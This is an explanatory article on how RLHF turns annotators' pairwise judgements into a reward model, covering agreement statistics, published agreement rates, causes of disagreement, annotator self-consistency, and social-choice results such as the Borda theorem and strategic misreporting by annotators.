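# Annotator agreement as a training signal for AI, and whose values pooled feedback teaches

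## How human judgements become a reward, and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most people can read two replies and say which they prefer, even though no one can write a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary. A developer collects thousands of these judgements, trains a separate model to predict them, and then trains the language model to produce text that the predictor scores highly.

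Annotators, the people who supply the judgements, are usually paid contractors, and they often disagree. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which different annotators give the same item the same label. Social scientists and linguists have long used it to check the quality of hand-labelled data. In RLHF, it also helps determine whose judgements influence the model and how strongly.

### One preference pair, from screen to model

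*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early and detailed account of the procedure, which OpenAI used to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a vet assistant writes that local fleas have survived every treatment except a drug named Comfortis, and asks whether it harms dogs. According to summary A, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis. According to summary B, nothing has worked and Comfortis is not a long-term solution. Both summaries misreport the post, so an annotator has to decide which mistake is less serious. The post, the two summaries and the annotator's choice make up one preference pair.

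To guide annotators' choices, the researchers listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. They told annotators that practice and feedback would teach them the trade-offs.

Suppose the annotator picks B. The website also recorded how confident the annotator was, but the training formula uses only the direction of the choice. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes it as near-universal practice for developers to reduce answers to "chosen" and "rejected", even when annotators answer on a graded scale. Some scales have no midpoint, so even an annotator with no preference has to pick a direction.

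The reward model comes next. It is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores, links those numbers to choices:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In words, the chance that an annotator prefers B depends only on how far B's score exceeds A's. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss:

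loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The flea pair adds 0.31 to the sum used to compute that average if the reward model already scores B one point above A, and 1.31 if it scores A one point above B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these values, so the zero point is a convention.

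The reward gap preserves little information about how annotators disagree. If 100 annotators judged the flea pair and 73 chose B, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1. The gap would be the same whether 27 people firmly preferred A or all 100 would each pick A about a quarter of the time.

Two years later, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. One ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, all from the same person on the same prompt. A dataset can therefore contain far more comparisons than separate opinions.

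In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty for straying from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores highly only because its training data contained nothing similar.

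Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It scores each response by β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which measures how much more probable training has made that response, and uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Measuring agreement

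Percentage agreement, written Aₒ for "observed", is the number of items on which two annotators give the same label, divided by the number of items. It is easy to read and hard to compare across tasks, because two people who label at random also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain the usual correction. Estimate the agreement that chance alone would produce, Aₑ, and ask what share of the remaining room the annotators filled:

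κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

For Cohen's kappa (κ), chance agreement is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own label frequencies but assigned those labels to items at random. It equals the sum, over all labels k, of P₁(k) × P₂(k), where P₁(k) and P₂(k) are the shares of items to which annotators 1 and 2 give label k. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Two annotators comparing pairs of responses might each pick the first response half the time and agree on 73 of every 100 pairs. Two others checking answers for safety might each mark 90 of every 100 answers safe and agree on 86.

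| | Comparing responses | Checking safety |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Room above chance | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Room filled | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The safety checkers agree more often but get the lower kappa because nearly all their agreement could arise by chance. Two people who each say "safe" nine times in ten would be expected to agree on 82 answers in 100 without reading any of them. In the counts behind the table, the checkers agreed that 83 answers were safe and 3 were unsafe, and they disagreed on the other 14. They therefore agreed on only 3 of the 17 answers that at least one of them flagged.

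Statisticians argue about whether this behaviour is a fault. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two tables with 85% raw agreement, where kappa is 0.70 in one and 0.32 in the other. In a third table, agreement is 90% but kappa is slightly negative, because the observers never agree on the rare label. They call this a paradox and recommend a different statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. The better choice seems to depend on what the labels are for. A developer training a model to recognise unsafe answers needs the warning that a kappa of 0.22 gives, but raw agreement is enough for one who only wants to know how many labels would change if a colleague had done the work.

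The issue mostly disappears for ordinary preference pairs. If the developer shuffles which response comes first, each annotator picks the first about half the time, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 2Aₒ − 1.

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. On a graded scale that is too harsh: "B is slightly better" and "B is much better" are closer than "B is much better" and "A is much better". Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels a distance, which is 0 for identical labels and larger for worse clashes, and compares the average observed distance, Dₒ, with the average expected by chance, Dₑ:

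κ (weighted) = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators disagree on 12 of 100 utterances. Six of the disagreements have a distance of 1 and six have a distance of 0.5, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.09. The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is 0.49, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.82, slightly above the unweighted 0.80. The analyst chooses the distances, and different choices would give a different value.

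Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, but defines chance differently. Dₒ is the average distance between two labels on the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole pool, regardless of item or annotator. Alpha therefore works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which suits RLHF, where each annotator sees only some of the items. For the two cases in the table, alpha is about 0.46 and 0.23, almost the same as kappa. Content analysts commonly require an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. By that convention neither set of labels would be usable, although 73% agreement is close to what both OpenAI teams reported.

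A high agreement coefficient does not show that the labels are correct, because two observers can share a prejudice and agree on something false, as Artstein and Poesio point out. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence. Their strict coding rules produced high agreement, but also put a comedy show of home videos in the same category as an action series about a Texas ranger. The annotators had agreed on how to apply the rules, but few viewers would have grouped the two programmes together.

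### Where agreement enters training

Developers can act on agreement at five points, beginning with the choice of annotators. Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators to match the researchers' judgements, tracked how often they agreed, and fired the lowest performers. Ouyang and colleagues selected annotators using a screening test that measured how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups.

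Developers can also drop items with low agreement, on the grounds that they are too hard or too ambiguous to learn from. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. The model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but it still learned something, and leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement did not help.

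When several people have judged the same item, a developer can keep the label that most of them chose. In the summarisation project, the majority label from three annotators matched the researchers' label 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator's label. The team still collected one label for most comparisons, because it could then get more comparisons for the same money.

A fourth option is to weight the loss by multiplying each pair's term by a number that rises with agreement, so that contested pairs affect the scores less. Soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each response, have a related effect. If a share p chose B, the pair's term becomes −[p log σ(gap) + (1 − p) log σ(−gap)], where the gap is B's score minus A's. An even split then trains the reward model to score the two responses equally.

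Finally, agreement between annotators is used to judge a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the model scores the annotator's choice higher. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward model predicted the choices of the annotators it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and that those annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The model may still have had room to improve, because a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree. If 83% of annotators favour one response in every pair, two random annotators agree only 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), but a model that always predicts the favoured response is right 83% of the time.

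### Error, or difference between people

What a developer should do at these five points depends on what disagreement represents. One tradition treats it as error around a single right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, treated clinicians' conflicting reports on a patient as noisy readings of one true state. Their method starts with a guess at the true states, estimates how often each clinician's reports differ from them, revises the guess to give reliable clinicians more weight, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. On this view, a majority label is better than the individual labels it combines, and an annotator who often dissents is unreliable.

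In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) called the belief that each item has one truth a myth of annotation. They argued that disagreement carries information about which items are vague and the range of reasonable interpretations. If so, taking the majority label discards that information, and the dissenter may be the only panel member who represents the view of a large group outside it.

Kraus and Kroll try to reconcile the two by sorting tasks. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one answer, so disagreement is noise. Identifying sexist language draws on people's own experience and beliefs, so disagreement is mostly signal, with some carelessness mixed in. The scheme is sensible, but a single preference pair can involve both kinds of question. An annotator comparing two summaries of the flea post judges with one click both whether they misstate the post, which is a matter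 of fact, and which misstatement matters more, which is a matter of judgement. Some disagreement also remains when the instructions are good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from an earlier OpenAI project, reported significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent.

Agreement rates alone cannot show which of the two readings is right. If every pair has a right answer and everyone, researchers included, independently finds it 83% of the time, two people agree on 72% of pairs. The majority of three annotators then matches a researcher on 78%, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured in their summarisation study. But the same rates follow if there are no right answers and, on every pair, 83% of people sincerely prefer one response and 17% the other. To tell the cases apart, researchers need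 to know whether the same annotator gives the same answer when asked again, and whether dissent is concentrated among particular people. In a separate chapter on agreement studies, Artstein similarly warns that one overall coefficient can hide differences between items and between annotators.

### Whose values the score expresses

The language model learns from the score, a single number derived from many people's choices under someone's instructions. There are four candidates for whose values the score reflects.

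The reward might represent the average view of the wider population that the annotators happen to sample, or only the views of those particular annotators. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model with a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and made no claim to broader human values. To test how much the learned preferences depended on individuals, they trained reward models on four-fifths of the annotators. The models predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, not far below the 72.4% for annotators in the training set. That suggests the annotators largely shared a standard, but the same company had recruited and instructed them all.

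The shared standard might be that of whoever wrote the instructions. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired annotators because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. Lambert says it is an open question whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and notes that outsiders usually don't see the instructions.

The pooled score may also represent no individual annotator's preferences. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each response wins one of its two match-ups by two votes to one and loses the other by the same margin, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, even though no annotator is indifferent between them. When the votes are less evenly balanced, pooling can rank responses by Borda score, the average probability that a response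 is preferred to another drawn from the candidates. That ranking may also differ from every annotator's own.

The candidates lead to different predictions. If the score belongs to the particular annotators, it should change when different people are hired under the same instructions. If it belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, it should change when the same annotators are given rewritten instructions. If it belongs to the crowd, it should stay the same when annotators are replaced, as long as the sample remains representative. If it belongs to no one, a score trained on any one person or group alone should fit that person's or group's choices better than the pooled score does.

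## Records of how often annotators agree, and why they do not

When two annotators choose between the same two responses, they usually agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Agreement depends on the responses, the question asked and who the annotators are, so a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers collected the labels.

### Published agreement rates

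Annotators disagree more on close comparisons than on easy ones. In OpenAI's summarisation project, two annotators agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues did the task themselves, they agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one, and on about 65% of the hardest. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. The original disagreement may have been an error, corrected when discussion alerted one researcher to a mistake in a summary, or there may have been no error and one researcher deferred to the other.

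How annotators are selected and instructed probably affects agreement too, although the early projects differ in too many ways to isolate either effect. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among their training annotators and 77.3% in a second group hired without a screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its annotators on 320 comparisons, which it describes as poor compared with OpenAI's results. Anthropic had largely let annotators apply their own ideas of a helpful or harmful reply, and had chosen them for the quality of their writing and conversation without filtering for agreement. The rate was low even though Anthropic had dropped every comparison in which the annotator reported the weakest available preference.

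The wording of the question has a clearer effect. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and safety, and agreed on 69.0% and 66.5% of pairs respectively. When the researchers asked for one overall preference on responses from the same round, agreement fell to 61.7%. Each annotator then had to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, so two people who agreed on both qualities could still choose differently. Annotators in that project agreed less on safety than on helpfulness, but *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found the opposite. Its student annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons, after picking out the features that mattered most for each prompt.

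Annotators screened for basic competence still disagree often. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, first required annotators to get at least nine of ten obvious pairs right. On the benchmark's pairs, each annotator agreed with the others 67.0% of the time on average, and between 59.5% and 74.3% depending on the type of task. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' agency, used 468 annotators and included attention checks. The alpha between one annotator's score and the mean of the others' was only 0.320. OpenAI's model o3 came closer to the human mean, at 0.583, but that doesn't make it the better judge, because a model that predicts average opinion well will match it more closely than most individuals do.

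Annotators who apply a fixed scheme can agree much more. *HarmThoughts* (2026) used eight annotators who had passed a test on the paper's taxonomy of harmful reasoning. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.74 in one group of four and 0.80 in the other. The test admitted people who applied the taxonomy as the researchers did, so some of that agreement comes from selection. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for whether prompts are harmful, on a dataset deliberately filled with borderline prompts that an existing safety filter had misclassified.

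Open-ended chat produced the lowest kappas. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both datasets of preference pairs. Using raw percentages to compare these with the harm labels could mislead. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two linguistics students agreed on 85% of decisions about whether to remove a text as harmful, but their kappa was 0.46. In a preference task with shuffled responses, 73% agreement gives the same kappa.

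| Source | Task | Who judged | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | Usually one annotator per pair, several on a shared subset | Agreement between two annotators | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to instructions | Training annotators; held-out annotators | Agreement between two annotators | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Pairs of chat replies | Annotators and researchers | Agreement between the two groups | About 63% |
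| *Safe RLHF* | Pairs, judged on helpfulness; safety; overall | Crowdsourced annotators | Percentage agreement | 69.0%; 66.5%; 61.7% |
| *RMB* | Pairs, judged on helpfulness; harmlessness | Students | Percentage agreement | 70%; 86% |
| *HREF* | Pairs of responses to instructions | Four annotators per pair | Each annotator against the others | 67.0% |
| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of chat replies | Four annotators per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
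| HelpSteer2, in Zhang and colleagues | Separate scores for two chat replies | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Scores for assistants' responses | About five annotators per response | Alpha, one annotator against the others' mean | 0.320 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Harm of borderline prompts | Two or more annotators per prompt | Kappa, after reducing four labels to two | 0.55 |
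| *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* | Whether to remove a text | Two annotators per text | Kappa | 0.46 |
| *HarmThoughts* | Type of harmful reasoning | Two groups of four annotators | Fleiss' kappa | 0.74; 0.80 |

The rows from 2023 onwards cover research datasets and benchmarks. They don't include the agreement rate for the feedback used to train any commercial assistant of 2025 or 2026, and the developers of those assistants may have used different annotators, instructions and responses.

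### Ten causes of disagreement

Researchers need each annotator's label to find out why annotators disagree, but the makers of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally published only combined labels. The public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the most contested samples, so its annotators appear to agree more often than they did. Zhang and colleagues worked with the individual labels for the full sets, about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2.

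MultiPref's annotators compared two responses directly and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the difference between the two scores into a preference, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, but pairs with significant preferences on both sides were more common in HelpSteer2 (15%) than in MultiPref (11%).

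Such rates also depend on how many annotators judge each pair. If 83% of people favour one response in every pair, two annotators will agree 72% of the time, but a panel of three will split on 42% of pairs and a panel of four on 52%. The gap between 39% and 24% is therefore weak evidence that one group of annotators was more divided than the other.

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. The percentages below add up to about 160 for each dataset because one pair can have several causes.

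| Cause | What annotators compared | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes the server and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Advice on a gold or silver necklace, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
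| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one of which brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked how to discipline a pet physically, one reply rejects the idea and the other suggests ways | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one reply declares it impossible to evaluate and the other tries an interpretation | 4% | 4% |
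| Complying or refusing | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one reply refuses and the other engages | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A reply to a question about number theory recommends a method meant for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The examples make that plausible, since two people can both read carefully and still disagree because one wants a quick answer about a necklace and the other wants every consideration laid out.

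The tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers assigned the causes themselves. Three of them classified another 50 pairs from each dataset to test the scheme. Their agreement, measured by alpha with partial credit for overlapping lists of causes, was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. The MultiPref figure barely reaches the level at which content analysts draw tentative conclusions, and the HelpSteer2 figure falls below it.

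It is also hard to know whether length decided anyone's choice, even when one reply is seven times as long as the other. The researchers classified only pairs on which annotators disagreed. If pairs on which everyone agreed differ in length just as often, length explains little of the disagreement. A disagreement caused by a careless click could also be classified under "length" or "format", since almost any two responses differ in some such way. The taxonomy shows that most contested pairs gave annotators a reasonable ground for disagreeing, but not how often that was why they disagreed.

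The causes of disagreement also vary with the prompts. Disagreements over which of two refusals is better appear in a fifth of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where annotators tried to provoke harmful replies. A developer who changes the prompts may change the main source of disagreement even if the annotators stay the same.

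### Forced choice and acceptability

Some disagreement may arise only because annotators have to choose between responses. Suppose three people find responses A and B equally good. If they must pick one, two might pick A and one B, and the developer records a dissenter. If the developer instead asks whether each response is acceptable, all three accept both, and the developer records complete agreement. Asking about acceptability can also produce disagreement that a forced choice would not, because three people who all prefer A may disagree about whether B is good enough.

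In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian annotators whether AI responses were acceptable. They took topics from Malaysian online discussions, had a language model write prompts about them, and generated three responses to each prompt using three different models. Three annotators reviewed each of 107 prompts, marking every response as acceptable or not and giving a short reason. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

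On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three annotators. Chua and colleagues call the additional responses a hidden consensus. A method that keeps only one winner per prompt would discard them. They suggest that 79% is probably an underestimate, because they assigned prompts at random and some annotators may have lacked the relevant regional or ethnic background.

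With only three annotators, however, a majority is easy to reach. The annotators accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the chance of at least two out of three accepting a given response would be:

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

With 0.72 in place of 0.65, the same formula gives about an 80% chance that at least two of a prompt's three responses pass, almost exactly what the study found. Requiring unanimous acceptance changes little. Two or more responses met that standard on 23 prompts, compared with about 20 expected if acceptance were random.

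The annotators probably didn't accept responses at random, since they had to give reasons and the published reasons are coherent. But the 79% figure would be the same if they had. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found no correlation between how many responses a person accepted and how often that person sided with the majority. That check is weak because there were only 20 annotators and each one supplies one of the three votes. Even a response that someone accepts at random has an 88% chance of getting the second vote it needs for a majority.

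A simpler result is more reliable because it does not depend on a majority threshold. In 225 of 321 cases (70%), an annotator accepted more than one response to a prompt, and all 20 annotators accepted more than one on average. This suggests that a forced choice would often have made them rank responses they considered good enough. Chua and colleagues did not ask the same people to choose between responses, so it is unknown how much disagreement this would have created, and someone who accepts two responses may still strongly prefer one.

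Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model gives a response that narrowly loses only a slightly lower score, so the training data still reflect its support. The study's single-winner method keeps only the winner, and it had to break ties for first place on 44 of the 107 prompts. The tie-breaking rule might explain why response A won the most prompts under that method even though response B had more acceptances overall.

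### Whether annotators agree with themselves

When each person judges an item only once, carelessness and a minority view look the same in the data. Someone who misread the flea post and someone who thinks summary A's mistake is less serious will both have clicked A. Asking each person again could distinguish the two. If annotators agree 72% of the time because each errs independently on 17% of pairs, one annotator asked twice will also give the same answer 72% of the time. If the disagreement comes from a settled minority of 17% on each pair, each annotator will repeat their own answer every time.

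None of the rates in the first table measures how often annotators agree with their own earlier choices. Stiennon and colleagues checked for changing standards by including comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human ones in most batches. The share of choices going to each side stayed roughly constant. This check could reveal drift across the workforce, but it could miss individuals changing their minds in both directions, because those changes can cancel out in the group average.

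In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated judgements in existing data, prompted by a concern from survey research. Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question at different times gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion to report. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once and given it scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

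The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real preference. In 14 more, they thought the annotator had constructed a preference on the spot. For example, an annotator may have found a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model balanced at first and evasive later. These are the researchers' interpretations of pairs of scores. They selected the 44 cases for the large gaps between those scores, so the cases show that such reversals happen but not how often.

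For nearly identical items in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues report gaps of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports such gaps in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). The two rates differ too much for either to serve as an estimate of how often annotators contradict themselves.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in the data from *PluriHarms* (2026). Annotators based in the US rated how harmful it would be to answer each prompt accurately and helpfully. They rated requests, not model responses, and nobody rated the same prompt twice. "Inconsistent" here means that a person's ratings varied widely within one theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of prompts that the same person had rated. Someone who gives a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 80 will tend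 to count as less consistent than someone who gives both 80, although the first person may be judging more carefully.

To estimate the effect on labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, 17 prompts got the opposite label when panels were drawn from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and 11 did when panels were drawn from the less consistent half. Since removing the consistent people also changes labels, some reversals may just reflect close votes and a different panel.

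The filter also shifts the labels toward "harmful", because the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. It might remove noise, or it might remove more permissive people who draw finer distinctions. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which counts against the idea that the filter removes an identifiable group, though the people it removes may still judge harm differently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

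The closest thing to a controlled test in these records uses three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that make the same request in different words. In 281 comparisons of one person's ratings of both versions, 70.8% of the rating pairs were within 15 points and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and with only three pairs, a single debatable match would affect the result considerably.

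Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items later, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 bill. Repeats would identify people who answer nearly at random, but consistent annotators can still interpret the task differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass the test and keep disagreeing until someone asks them what they think the word means.

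## Mathematical results on what pooled comparisons teach a reward model

Suppose every annotator is careful and would give the same answers if asked again. All disagreement then reflects differences between people, and researchers can derive what a reward model learns from it. Much of the mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The results assume idealised data, so they show what pooling can do to a set of preferences but not how often this happens in practice.

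In a hypothetical case, 100 annotators have preferences among three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. Sixty prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A. The developer shows random pairs of responses to random annotators and pools the answers.

| | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
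| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | – | 0.20 |

Each Borda score is the average of the shares in its row. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these labels ranks B first, A second and C third, an order that none of the 100 annotators holds.

### The Borda theorem

A Bradley-Terry reward model always ranks responses by Borda score if it has unlimited data and can score each response independently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF with hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not given to the reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the core of the result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and give a short proof.

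Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z, and r(y) for the score of y. Each pair adds this term to the loss:

−[P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))]

1. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. For one pair, that derivative is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual share. Adding up over all of y's rivals gives: sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum of P(y, z). The model's predicted wins for y therefore match its actual wins in total.
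2. Now let y also compete against itself and count the result as half a win. This adds ½ to both sides, because σ(0) = ½. The left side becomes F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the candidates, y included. F is the same function for every response.
3. F increases with t, because each σ does. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has more actual wins. Every response has the same number of rivals, so ranking by wins is the same as ranking by Borda score.

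In the example, if A's score is set at 0, B gets about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The model then predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, 78% prefer A to C and 82% prefer B to C. The true figures are 60%, 60% and 100%. Every prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each response. For A, the predicted 42% and 78% have the same sum as the true 60% and 60%.

The proof holds even if no annotator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that the exact share is available for every pair, that training can adjust each response's score without affecting the others, and that the developer draws pairs evenly. If some responses appear more often than others, wins against them count for more.

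The loss must also have a minimum. It has none if everyone prefers one response to all the others, because training can keep reducing the loss by raising that response's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to handle this case, and they prove that the ranking still follows the Borda count.

Small differences in reward can cause large differences in behaviour. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal language model produces each response with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model produces A, B and C equally often and β is 0.1, B's reward lead of 0.31 over A makes B about 21 times as likely as A. The trained model gives B about 95% of the time, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A.

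### The same annotators with different preprocessing

If the developer takes the majority label for each pair before training, A comes first because it beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40. B beats C by 100 to 0. A reward model trained on these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce labels to a majority vote.

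In practice, a developer takes the majority vote of a small panel rather than of everyone. The majority prefers A to B in 65% of randomly drawn panels of three and 68% of panels of five. In this example, A overtakes B once it wins more than two-thirds of its labels, so going from three annotators per pair to five changes which response comes first.

| Labels used for training | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order learned |
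|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual label, or soft labels | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B, A, C |
| Majority of three annotators | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.18 | B, A, C |
| Majority of five annotators | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.16 | A, B, C |
| Majority of all 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | A, B, C |

The scores in the table are Borda scores calculated from the processed labels. Soft labels give the same result as individual labels because the two produce the same loss. A developer who drops every pair with less than 70% agreement keeps only the comparison between B and C and learns nothing about A.

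The 100 people hold the same views throughout, so the order the model learns depends not just on the annotators' values but also on a preprocessing decision that developers may regard as a technical detail.

### Why annotators can gain by misreporting

The 60 annotators who like A best can make it win by lying. If 21 of them choose C over B, B's share against C falls from 100% to 79% and its Borda score falls to 0.595. A's score stays at 0.60, so A now comes first. The 21 lie only when comparing B with C and answer truthfully in every comparison involving A.

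Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known of this weakness in the Borda count, and that RLHF inherits it. Majority labels would remove the incentive to lie in this example, because A already wins and the other 40 annotators can't change that by lying.

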